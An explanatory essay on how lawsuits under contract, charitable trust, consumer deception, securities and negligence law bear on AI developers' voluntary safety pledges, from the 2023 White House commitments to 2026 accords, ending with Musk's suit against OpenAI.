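# How litigation affects voluntary AI safety commitments and industry self-regulation

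## What AI developers have promised, and who can take them to court

Voluntary AI safety commitments, or pledges, are public promises by AI developers to do or refrain from something when no law required it at the time. Since 2023 the largest developers have pledged to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft, publish the test results and, in some cases, stop work on a model whose risks they cannot control. Most of these pledges are unenforceable, meaning that nobody has a direct legal right to make the company keep them. Pledges are part of the industry's self-regulation, the rules that companies set and police for themselves, alone or jointly.

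Even when an AI company's pledge is unenforceable, a customer, an investor or a state government may sue the company over its conduct under general fraud, negligence or competition law and cite the pledge as evidence. Such suits began to appear in 2024 and became much more common in 2026. It is not obvious whether they make the pledges stronger or weaker. The effect depends partly on what the companies promised and in what form.

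### The White House and Seoul commitments

On 21 July 2023, seven companies made eight promises that they had negotiated with the Biden administration. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* names them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

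The official text is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised "internal and external red-teaming", which means having people attack a model on purpose to find out what harm it can do, with attention to biological and chemical weapons, hacking and the ability of models to copy themselves. They also promised to:

- share information about risks with one another and with governments;
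- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy and run;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- help users recognise AI-made images and sound;
- publish a report on each significant new model;
- research harms to society such as bias;
- build AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change.

Some of these promises bind companies much more firmly than others. An outsider can check whether a company has kept a promise to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases", but can check almost nothing about a commitment "generally to empowering trust and safety teams". The difference matters in court because judges dismiss claims that rest on puffery, meaning praise or aspiration so vague that no reasonable person would rely on it.

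Two clauses limit the 2023 text. Where it mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and anything else on the market at the time. And the companies meant the promises to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Congress has passed no such law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that three serious bills were before Congress in early December 2026, and that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. So the 2023 commitments seem to still apply by their own terms, although some states have passed laws on some of the same issues and the text doesn't say whether state rules count.

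Ten months later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies went further. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the text, lists as signatories all seven companies from July 2023, along with Cohere, IBM, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, xAI, the Emirati organisations G42 and Technology Innovation Institute, and China's Zhipu.ai.

 The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more organisations had signed by 7 February 2025.

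Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to state in it the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. In the strictest promise, a company that cannot keep a model's risks below its thresholds undertakes "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". But each company sets its own thresholds, with outside input "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. The signatories may also change their approach, provided they explain the change publicly. The Seoul text has no end date, so it too still stands.

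### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. These policies usually take an "if-then" form. For example, if tests show that a model could give real help to someone building a biological weapon, the company adds specified protections before release or holds the model back. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025, and noted that most risk management of this kind remains voluntary.

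Developers published many of their voluntary safety commitments around the French summit in February 2025. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* lists new or updated documents from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42. Anthropic already had its Responsible Scaling Policy. The companies took a common outline from the Seoul summit, but each chose its own tests and wording and can revise them without asking the others. Outside auditors have scored developers on how far they keep their promises, with uneven results.

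### The pledges of 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives, representing Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the accord at length. According to those quotations, each company undertakes to "implement robust internal controls" over its models during training and use, assign an internal team to check those controls, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this work. The accord created no new regulatory requirement. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms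 should police themselves.

The accord set no deadlines, but the companies accepted some in December after a meeting with the government's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

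In November, six countries and ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere, backed a second joint pledge in Paris. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) starts from the premise that no state, company or international organisation "can solely manage all these risks". BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments did not sign, and BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

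"Voluntary" commitments can differ in how free companies are to refuse them. In June 2026 Trump ordered a scheme under which developers can submit their most capable models for government testing before release. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* notes that the order rules out mandatory approval, but questions how free the companies really are to decline. Hashim and colleagues go further, arguing that a bill requiring a licence for each advanced model would in effect write the administration's current practice into law.

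### The Frontier Model Forum

AI companies can meet to work on joint promises through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta later joined. The Forum's *Our mission* lists three tasks: to identify best practices and support standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. Member companies fund the Forum through fees and have representatives on its board. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that members were using the Forum to exchange information about Chinese competitors who train models on the outputs of American ones.

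The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* criteria require an applicant to publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing the risks of its models, and to show that its safety reviews "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment". The Forum's pages on its mission and membership don't mention a way for outsiders to complain about a member, or any fine, suspension or expulsion. The Forum may still have such powers, since associations often keep rules on expulsion in their bylaws, but nothing on these pages suggests that it judges its members. A user who thinks a member has broken its safety framework would therefore have little reason to go to the Forum, and a court may be the only body left that can compel the member to respond.

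Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a standards body by early 2027, with the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to press reports summarised in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). They are modelling it on FINRA, which writes rules for American brokerage firms and can fine or expel them. The new body would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) adds that it would set benchmarks for the three companies' public safety commitments. FINRA, however, works under a federal regulator, and federal law requires most brokers to belong to it. The AI companies had wanted federal oversight too, but the executive order that would have provided it stalled inside the administration. The founders have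 not announced what enforcement powers their body would have, and Meta rejects industry-wide coordination.

### How the law sorts these promises

A safety framework is a promise by one company. The main legal risk is that the company does not follow it. A plaintiff may then bring a deception claim, which alleges under consumer protection law that the company misled the public about its product or practices. A plaintiff who has suffered harm may also use the framework to show what a careful developer would have done.

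When competitors promise something together, as they did at Seoul and in the 2026 accord, each of them runs those same risks and can also face an antitrust suit for making the promise jointly. Antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to hold back a product can look like one even if the motive is safety. The accord's signatories agreed to "meet regularly to establish standards". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that this may raise antitrust concerns, and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

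A legislature can also require companies to keep their promises, as California's SB 53 does for large developers' safety frameworks. A company that violates its framework can then be violating the statute, and the state doesn't have to prove that anyone was deceived. The company usually still controls much of the framework's wording, which gives it a reason to word its commitments carefully.

### How a civil suit runs

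A US civil suit begins when the plaintiff files a complaint, a document that sets out what the defendant allegedly did, which laws it allegedly broke and what the plaintiff wants. The allegations are one side's account, and no judge has tested them yet.

The defendant usually responds with a motion to dismiss. The judge then assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and asks whether they would amount to a breach of the law. Many claims about corporate promises fail at this stage, often because the judge regards the promise as puffery. If the claim survives, the plaintiff has shown only that the case can proceed.

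The next stage is discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and its witnesses answer questions under oath. For safety pledges, this may matter as much as the result of the case, because test records and internal messages can show whether staff followed the framework, and outsiders have few other ways to find out. Some of the material stays confidential, though.

A plaintiff who cannot wait for the case to end may ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order issued before trial that requires the defendant to do something or stop doing it. The plaintiff must normally show that it is likely to win, that it would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair, and that the order is fair to both sides and in the public interest. The judge's view of the case at this stage is provisional.

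Most suits end in a settlement, a private agreement in which the defendant typically pays or changes its conduct without admitting fault. This leaves the legal question undecided. Only a minority of cases reach trial, where a jury decides the facts in its verdict, and the losing side can appeal.

Who may sue, and for what, varies with the kind of harm:

| Who sues | Usual legal ground | What they usually seek |
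|---|---|---|
| Users | Deception, negligence, defective product; antitrust if competitors agreed to hold back a product | Money, changes to the product |
| Bereaved families | Wrongful death through negligence or a defective product | Money, safety measures |
| Investors | False or misleading statements to shareholders | Compensation for losses |
| Competitors | False advertising, antitrust | Money, an injunction |
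| Campaign groups | Consumer protection statutes that allow such groups to sue | An injunction |
| State attorneys general | Consumer protection, charity and AI statutes | Penalties, an injunction, a settlement with lasting duties |

A private plaintiff can sue in federal court only if it can show a concrete injury of its own. This makes it hard for campaign groups to sue, because their complaint is often that a company has put everybody at risk. State attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, can generally sue on the public's behalf without showing such an injury. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can also act against deceptive practices.

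### Two hypotheses about what lawsuits do

One hypothesis is that lawsuits make voluntary promises enforceable. Davis Wright Tremaine argued in 2023 that the White House commitments had no enforcement mechanism, but that a company that published a promise and then ignored it could face the FTC, which has treated broken public promises as deceptive before. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* applies similar reasoning to the 2026 accord and adds that outside audits could help courts tell recklessness from a true accident. Much depends on whether the FTC wants to act. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the task force that agreed the December deadlines with the companies, which might make him more attentive to a breach or less eager to punish a partner.

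Negligence law offers a second route to the same result. Courts decide whether a company met the standard of care, the conduct that the law expects of a reasonable company in the same position. Wildeford argues that courts look to what similar companies do, so a precaution that spreads through voluntary pledges can become the standard in later suits. If that is right, a company could not avoid that standard simply by deleting its own promise, because courts would still compare it with its competitors.

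The opposite hypothesis is that companies learn from suits to promise less. The developer writes the pledge, and its specific sentences create the legal exposure. After a suit against the developer or a competitor, its lawyers may find it easier to replace "will" with "aim to", add exceptions or drop the sentence than to change how the company builds models. The developer can also decline to sign joint pledges. Wildeford does not discuss this effect of litigation, but he makes a point that the hypothesis relies on, which is that companies can withdraw from voluntary commitments whenever they like, with few immediate consequences.

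His own example shows that companies also weaken pledges for commercial reasons. In 2018, after employee protests, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It removed the promise in 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. Weaker wording after a lawsuit is therefore not enough to show that the lawsuit caused it. Both hypotheses could also be true. A developer might keep its remaining promises more faithfully because it had first cut them down to what it was sure it could do. Determining which effect is larger requires tracking both the wording of the pledges and the companies' conduct.

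## Legal analysis: how a court can give effect to an unenforceable pledge

To sue over an unenforceable pledge, a plaintiff has to connect it to a duty that the law already imposes. That duty can come from five bodies of law: contract, charitable trusts, consumer deception, securities and negligence. They differ in who can sue, what the plaintiff must prove, what a court can order, and whether a developer can escape by withdrawing the pledge. Antitrust law is different because the plaintiff attacks a joint pledge instead of trying to enforce it.

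### Contract

A contract requires an exchange, and a public announcement rarely amounts to one. The public gives a developer nothing in return for its safety framework, and the developer has not offered to bind itself. Courts make exceptions when an offer is very definite. In 1892 an English court made the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company pay £100 to a woman who caught influenza after using its remedy, because the company had advertised that sum to anyone who did so and said it had deposited money in a bank to back the offer. AI safety pledges offer no such payment and don't ask anyone to do anything in return.

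Under promissory estoppel, American courts can also enforce a promise made without an exchange if someone relied on it to their detriment, the company should have expected that reliance, and refusing to enforce the promise would be unjust. A hospital that built its software on a particular model because the developer had pledged a safeguard might have an argument, but someone who never read the pledge would not.

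An outsider can enforce a contract between two other parties only if those parties intended to give the outsider that right. Factory workers in five countries, including China, Bangladesh and Nicaragua, tried to do this in *Doe v. Wal-Mart Stores, Inc.*, decided in 2009 by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Wal-Mart's supply contracts contained a code of labour standards and a statement that Wal-Mart "will undertake affirmative measures", such as factory inspections, to implement it. The workers alleged that only 8% of audits in 2004 were unannounced and that Wal-Mart's inspectors were pressured to pass factories that broke the code.

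The court assumed that all of this was true and still dismissed the case. It read the sentence as reserving a right for Wal-Mart to inspect, not as accepting a duty to do so. The sentence appeared under the heading "Right of Inspection", and the paragraph set out penalties for suppliers that broke the code but none for Wal-Mart if it failed to inspect. The workers also relied on the suppliers' promises to Wal-Mart to treat them properly, but they could not enforce those promises against Wal-Mart because a beneficiary can sue only the party that made the promise.

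The case is discouraging for anyone who hopes to enforce a safety framework this way. The workers lost at the first stage even though they had a signed contract that used the word "will". A framework written into a developer's contract with a government agency or a large customer would stand a better chance if the contract named the people the tests were meant to protect and set a consequence for skipping the tests, but a developer has little reason to offer those terms.

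A plaintiff who wins a contract claim normally gets money to cover the loss, and a court can order performance if money would be inadequate. Neither party can withdraw from a contract without the other's consent unless its terms allow it. But developers usually reserve the right to revise their safety frameworks, and a promise that a company can cancel whenever it likes generally commits it to too little to form a contract.

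### Charitable trusts

A charitable trust consists of assets that the law can require the holder to use for a public purpose. California courts apply this idea to nonprofit corporations. If a corporation's founding documents dedicate it to a charitable purpose, it must use its assets for that purpose, including any gifts it receives while the purpose is in effect. The directors can amend the purpose for the future, but the amendment does not lift the restriction on assets the corporation already holds.

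Withdrawing a pledge helps a nonprofit less than it helps an ordinary company. The remedies are also unusually strong. A court can block a sale or restructuring, order the return of assets and remove directors. To obtain one of these remedies, the plaintiff must show that the organisation held the assets for a particular purpose and used them, or was about to use them, for another.

Few people can sue to enforce a charitable trust. Its beneficiary is the public, so the state attorney general is the main enforcer. California also lets a charity's directors and officers sue, along with anyone the attorney general authorises. Donors usually cannot sue unless they attached enforceable conditions to their gifts, which was an obstacle for Elon Musk when he brought a charitable trust claim against OpenAI.

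The law also binds only charitable assets. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, but most of its competitors did not. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance, and they generally need to hold at least 2% of the shares between them.

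Even against a nonprofit, a charitable purpose is an imprecise way to enforce a safety pledge. A court can use a purpose such as ensuring that AI benefits humanity to stop directors from selling the organisation's assets to private investors at a low price. A judge would find it much harder to derive a duty to run a particular test before releasing a particular model. A specific pledge could help as evidence of how the directors understood the purpose, especially if they made it while asking for donations.

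### Deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, on a point likely to affect their choices. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Only the FTC can sue under section 5, but every state has its own consumer protection law, and state attorneys general have already used such laws against AI developers.

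The closest precedent for AI safety pledges is the enforcement of privacy policies. In the 1990s no general federal law required websites to publish a privacy policy, but many companies did so voluntarily, and the FTC began to treat broken policies as deceptive. GeoCities, a web hosting company, settled such charges in 1998. In 2002 the drug maker Eli Lilly settled over an email that revealed the addresses of 669 subscribers to its medication reminders. Lilly had sent the email by accident, but the FTC alleged that the company had promised confidentiality without taking the steps needed to provide it. A developer that promised to secure its model weights and then neglected to train its staff would be in a similar position.

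The money at stake is often small at first. Since the Supreme Court's 2021 ruling in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, the FTC has been unable to obtain refunds through the court procedure it had mostly relied on. But a company that settles usually accepts a 20-year order, and the FTC can seek penalties for each violation of it. Facebook's privacy promises were voluntary, but they became binding under an order it accepted when it settled FTC charges over them in 2011. In 2019 it paid $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated that order.

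Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses, promised not to rent out its customers' personal information, then rewrote its policy to allow this and rented out data it had collected under the old promise. The FTC brought charges, and Gateway settled in 2004. A company can therefore withdraw a promise for the future but may still owe something to people who dealt with it while the promise was in place. For AI developers, those people would mainly be customers who had already paid. If a developer clearly announced that it was dropping a pledge about future models, people who subscribed afterwards would find it hard to argue that the pledge had misled them.

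The privacy precedent may not fully apply to safety pledges. A privacy policy concerns the customer's own data, so it plausibly affects whether the customer signs up. Many safety pledges concern risks to strangers, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons, and a developer could argue that its customers never considered those pledges. The FTC presumes that express claims matter to consumers, but a company can try to prove otherwise.

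State law may reach further. In *Kasky v. Nike, Inc.* (California Supreme Court, 2002), a California resident sued Nike over its statements about the factories that made its shoes. Critics had alleged illegal pay, abuse and exposure to toxic chemicals. Nike replied in press releases and in letters to newspapers and university presidents that the workers received on average double the local minimum wage and were protected from abuse. Nike argued that these statements contributed to public debate, which the US Constitution protects much more strongly than advertising.

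The court disagreed by four votes to three. It considered the speaker, the audience and the content of the message. A business was making factual claims about its own operations to actual or potential customers, or to people likely to influence them, in order to sell its products. Such speech is commercial even if it does not look like an advertisement, and a state may prohibit it if it is false or misleading. The plaintiff then has to show only that the public is likely to be deceived. A developer's blog post about its safety testing could meet all three parts of the test, though the developer might argue that its audience was governments and researchers.

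Under these California laws, private plaintiffs can obtain an injunction and the return of money, and public prosecutors can also seek penalties. When *Kasky* began, anyone could sue on behalf of the public. California voters ended that in 2004 with Proposition 64, which requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property.

No court decided whether Nike's statements were false. The Cato Institute's essay *Nike v. Kasky* recounts that the US Supreme Court agreed to hear the company's appeal, then dismissed it in 2003 without a ruling. Nike settled for $1.5 million. To explain why false commercial speech gets less protection, the California court had cited the view that the profit motive makes businesses hard to deter from speaking. But after that court's ruling, Nike withheld its next corporate responsibility report from the public, apparently because of the lawsuit, and resumed publication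 only in 2005, with a report that named its factories.

Another difficulty with using deception law against a pledge is that a pledge describes the future, whereas Nike's statements described the present. A promise that a company later breaks was not necessarily false when the company made it. The plaintiff must show either that the company never meant to keep the promise or that, by leaving it on display, the company implied that it was currently keeping it.

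### Securities

To win a private fraud suit over a broken pledge under federal securities law, investors must prove that the company knowingly or with severe recklessness made a false or misleading statement on a point that matters to investors. They must also prove that they traded at a distorted price and lost money when the truth came out. Investors who win receive compensation. The Securities and Exchange Commission can also sue for penalties and injunctions.

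Many of these cases depend on whether a statement is puffery, and courts treat most general statements about values that way. Hewlett-Packard heavily promoted its ethics code after a spying scandal in 2006. In 2010 its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned after an inquiry found that he had violated the code, and the share price fell. A pension fund sued, and in 2017 the Ninth Circuit ruled against it in *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard*, describing the code as inherently aspirational. According to the law firm Benesch, the judges worried that a ruling for the fund could turn every breach of an ethics code into securities fraud. They also found that Hewlett-Packard had never implied that nobody would break the code.

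BP's investors had more success when they sued after the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people. Their complaint listed 46 allegedly misleading statements. In *In re BP P.L.C. Securities Litigation* (2012), a federal judge in Texas rejected most of them at the motion to dismiss, calling general claims of "progress" on safety "too squishy" to matter to an investor. But he allowed claims over several specific statements to proceed, including BP's estimate that it could recover about 491,721 barrels of oil a day after a spill. The investors alleged that BP then failed to contain a leak of about 60,000 barrels a day.

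Mondaq's *Southern District of Texas Offers Guidance as to the Types of Representations* compares two very similar statements by BP about its safety progress. "Safety remains our number one priority and we can see clear progress" was not actionable, but a claim of good progress on the Baker Panel's recommendations was actionable. That independent panel had reviewed BP's safety after an earlier refinery explosion and published a list of recommendations against which a court could measure the claim. An AI developer's safety framework could serve the same purpose, because once the developer tells investors that it is following the framework, a court can compare what it did with what the framework requires.

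Courts in other BP cases have also treated promises differently from reports. *9th Circuit Holds Forward-Looking Promise in SEC-Filed Agreement no Basis for Securities Fraud* (Posner, 2011) describes a suit over leaking pipelines in Alaska. BP had promised to operate its oilfield prudently in a contract that it filed with the regulator. The Ninth Circuit held that this promise could not support a fraud claim. Three years later, the same court considered BP's public statements about the condition of the pipelines and its compliance with environmental law. According to Crowell & Moring's *Ninth Circuit Sends Warning on 10(b)(5) Consequences of Corporate Environmental Communication*, it allowed claims over every statement except the chief executive's boast of "world class" monitoring systems. A developer that regularly publishes reports on how well it is keeping its pledges may therefore take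 on more legal risk than one that makes pledges and says nothing further. The 2012 BP ruling reduces that difference, since the judge accepted that constant repetition can turn a promise into a claim of present compliance.

Courts are inconsistent about which statements they treat as puffery. Massey Energy, a coal company, had called itself an industry leader in safety before an explosion killed 29 of its miners in 2010. It had reported an injury rate of 1.67 for 2009 and later corrected this to 2.33. When investors sued, the judge let them challenge the broader safety claims as well as the injury rate, because she thought a court could test those claims and because Massey had tied them to its commercial success. The case settled for $265 million, according to Labaton's *In re Massey Energy Co. Securities Litigation*, a page by the investors' lawyers.

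Most rulings have been more favorable to companies. A&O Shearman's *Southern District Of New York Pares Claims In Putative Class Action* (2022) reports that a judge let investors in the coal company Peabody proceed with claims about a specific mine fire but dismissed their other claims because the statements they challenged were puffery, opinion or protected statements about the future. Shearman & Sterling's *Southern District Of Texas Dismisses Securities* reports that, in a case against the oil company Anadarko, the court found that no reasonable investor would read general statements about safety compliance as a guarantee of full compliance.

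BP's investors had another setback in 2015, when an appeals court refused to let those who had bought shares before the spill sue as a class, because they had no acceptable way to calculate losses across the group. These were the investors most affected by BP's statements about safety. Claims about BP's estimates of the size of the leak, which concerned a short period and a definite number, progressed further in court.

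Withdrawing a pledge limits securities liability only for the future. People who bought shares while the pledge stood keep their claims, and news of the withdrawal may itself lower the share price and reveal their loss.

Companies whose shares already trade publicly have another defence. A 1995 federal law created a safe harbour for forward-looking statements, such as plans and forecasts. In a private suit, it protects a company if the company labelled the statement as forward-looking and added meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the plaintiffs cannot prove that the company knew the statement was false. A pledge about future models might well qualify.

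The U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements* limits its protection to companies that already have to file regular public reports, and separately excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the public. The usual justification is that investors know much less about a newly public company, which has no history of public reports or market prices to check its forecasts against. Even without the statutory protection, judges can still dismiss a claim if specific warnings made the forecast harmless.

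The rules for such an offering are also stricter about false statements. A company must file a registration statement, which includes the prospectus that investors read. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, buyers can sue the company over a false statement in that document without proving that it intended to deceive them or that they relied on the statement, as Hunton's *Omnicare Clarifies Standards for Liability for Statements of Opinion Under Section 11* explains. Phrasing a claim as an opinion only partly protects the company. National Law Review's *Omnicare US Supreme Court Issues Landmark Securities Decision* reports that a company can be liable for stating an untrue opinion that it did not hold, or for leaving out that it had no reasonable basis for the opinion. Anthropic's prospectus is subject to these rules, and deleting a pledge later would not change what the document said when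 investors bought.

### Negligence

In a negligence case, the pledge serves mainly as evidence, and the plaintiff need not have read it or bought anything. The plaintiff must show that the developer owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of care and thereby caused injury or property damage. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) notes that companies owe this duty by default to everyone they foreseeably put at risk. The usual remedy is compensation, limited in practice by what the company can pay.

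The leading American case on industry practice is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey because they had no working radio receivers and missed weather warnings that would have sent them into port. Only one line was then supplying its tugs with receivers, but Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owners liable, reasoning that a receiver was cheap and reliable and that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. A court can therefore treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care and still require more.

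*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) builds on this case to argue that voluntary AI standards "already carry legal force". Its main example is the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The framework's supplement on generative AI suggests that developers prepare a plan to halt any system that poses an unacceptable risk. The companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments cited the framework as a model for shared standards. The paper concludes that a developer without such a plan is probably breaching its duty of care, and would be liable for harm that follows.

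*The T.J. Hooper* gives only limited support for holding a company to a voluntary standard. Hand weighed the cost of a radio against the danger and reached his own view, without enforcing any written standard. A modern court could treat the NIST framework as a guide to reasonable care, though Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that such standards do not bind automatically. The court could also decide that a particular recommendation, such as having a plan to halt the system, was unnecessary. Even if it found the plan necessary, the plaintiff would still have to show that having one would have prevented the injury.

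American courts disagree about what to do when a company breaks its own rules, which is a bigger problem for their argument and one they don't address. In California, where many leading developers are based, the state supreme court held in *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968) that a jury may consider an organisation's own safety rules as evidence of what due care requires. The rules suggest that the organisation knew about the danger and thought the precaution practical, though they don't settle the question. New York's highest court took a narrower view in *Sherman v. Robinson* (1992), holding that a company's breach of its own rule is not evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care.

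The argument for the New York position goes back at least to 1898, when Minnesota's supreme court refused to let a jury use a streetcar company's rulebook against it. The court reasoned that the most careful companies would otherwise face the highest standard, and the easiest way to avoid liability would be to have no rules. The worry about AI safety pledges is essentially the same. But it seems odd to hide from a jury the best evidence of what the company believed about the risk.

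Voluntary standards carry the most weight in negligence cases when many companies follow them. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts generally treat a breach of industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, which supports Wildeford's argument about precautions that spread through pledges. A single developer's unusually strict threshold is much weaker evidence, and courts in some states may exclude it. The claim by Kierans and colleagues is therefore fairly well supported for shared practices, but poorly supported for the promises that go furthest beyond them.

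A promise can sometimes create a duty where none existed. Sections 323 and 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of case law that judges often follow, set out the rules. Under section 323, someone who undertakes to provide a service they should recognise as necessary for another person's safety must use reasonable care. They are liable for physical harm if their carelessness increased the risk or if the victim relied on them. Section 324A extends this to harm suffered by third parties. It also covers a company that took over a safety duty someone else owed to the victim.

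A plaintiff could argue that a developer that promised to test its models for hacking ability undertook to protect the people whom hackers might attack. But courts differ on whether a promise is enough if the company never began to carry it out. Skipping a promised test also does not obviously leave anyone less safe than if the developer had never promised it. Most victims will not have relied on the promise, although a business customer might have skipped its own tests because of it. The workers in *Doe v. Wal-Mart Stores, Inc.* made a similar claim. The court rejected it, reasoning that Wal-Mart had undertaken no obligation to protect them and that the inspections it did carry out created no duty to do more.

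A developer can usually abandon a duty it assumed through a pledge if it gives notice and does not leave people worse off than before. Its ordinary duty of care remains, because that duty never depended on the pledge. The text of the withdrawn pledge may also still be evidence that the developer understood the danger and knew of a way to address it.

Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that fear of liability could discourage companies from investigating or documenting their models' risks, because the records might later help a plaintiff. They suggest that legislatures could require this documentation or make it count in the developer's favour.

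### Two pledges compared

Suppose a developer has published one of two pledges. The precise one reads "we will not deploy a model above threshold X without safeguard Y", where X is a score on a test of hacking ability and Y is a filter that blocks requests for malicious code. The vague one reads "we aim to deploy responsibly". The developer then releases a model that scored above X, without the filter. A criminal uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies.

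| Route | Precise pledge | Vague pledge | Effect of withdrawing it before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Fails, unless a contract includes the pledge and the plaintiff has rights under it | Fails, and would be too indefinite to enforce even in a contract | Ends the exposure, unless a contract fixed the promise |
| Charitable trust | Some evidence of a nonprofit developer's purpose; irrelevant to most companies | Adds nothing to the purpose in the founding documents | Does not free assets that the nonprofit already holds |
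| Deception | Good claim for the FTC or a state if the pledge was still on display and mattered to customers | Probably puffery | Protects against claims by later customers if the notice is clear |
| Securities | Good claim if the developer told investors that it was complying; weaker if it only made the promise | Usually puffery, though the Massey ruling shows some risk | Protects against claims by later investors only |
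| Negligence | Useful evidence in California; a New York court may exclude it if Y exceeds reasonable care | Weak evidence, but the developer still owes reasonable care | Ordinary duty of care remains |

In this example, the precise pledge never carries less legal risk for the developer than the vague one, and it carries considerably more for deception and securities claims. Both developers released the same model without the same filter, and the result was the same. The FTC could probably bring a case against the developer that had told the public what it would do, but would struggle to bring one against the other. Developers therefore have a legal incentive to keep their pledges vague, and their lawyers could recognize it before any court had ruled on an AI pledge.

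The reward is much smaller in negligence, the only claim that offers the patient's family a realistic chance of compensation. Whichever pledge the developer made, the family can ask why the model lacked the filter, and they can point to other developers that used one, if any did. They would still have to prove that the filter would have stopped the criminal and that the developer should have foreseen the misuse, and the wording of the pledge helps only a little with either.

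The comparison also changes if the developer keeps its promise. A developer that installed the filter and recorded its tests can show a jury that it took care, while a vague statement of good intentions gives it nothing to show. A precise pledge is therefore a legal risk mainly for a developer that thinks it may break it. That gives developers a reason to keep their promises, but they can also lower the risk with a precise pledge that would do very little for safety, by setting threshold X so high that no model they plan to build will reach it.

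## Court records: suits over one developer's promises

OpenAI has been the main defendant in suits over an AI developer's safety promises. Bereaved parents, one of its founders and at least nine states have sued it, citing statements that range from its founding mission to a slogan about parental controls. Anthropic, by contrast, went to court to defend limits it had set on how customers could use its models.

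### Musk and the nonprofit mission

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. Elon Musk, one of its founders, gave it $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018. The next year OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, in which Microsoft invested. Musk sued in 2024. According to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, he accused OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman of breaking a promise to keep the company a nonprofit.

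Musk mainly claimed that his donations had created a charitable trust and that OpenAI breached it by using them to build a business. He also claimed unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else, and accused Microsoft of helping. Gold and Delouya (2026) report in *Musk loses case against OpenAI* that he wanted more than $130 billion paid to OpenAI's nonprofit arm, Altman and Brockman removed, and the company's restructuring undone.

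OpenAI denied making the promise. Its lawyers argued that Musk's donations came with no commitment to remain a nonprofit, that he had himself pushed for a for-profit arm, and that he sued only after founding a competitor, xAI.

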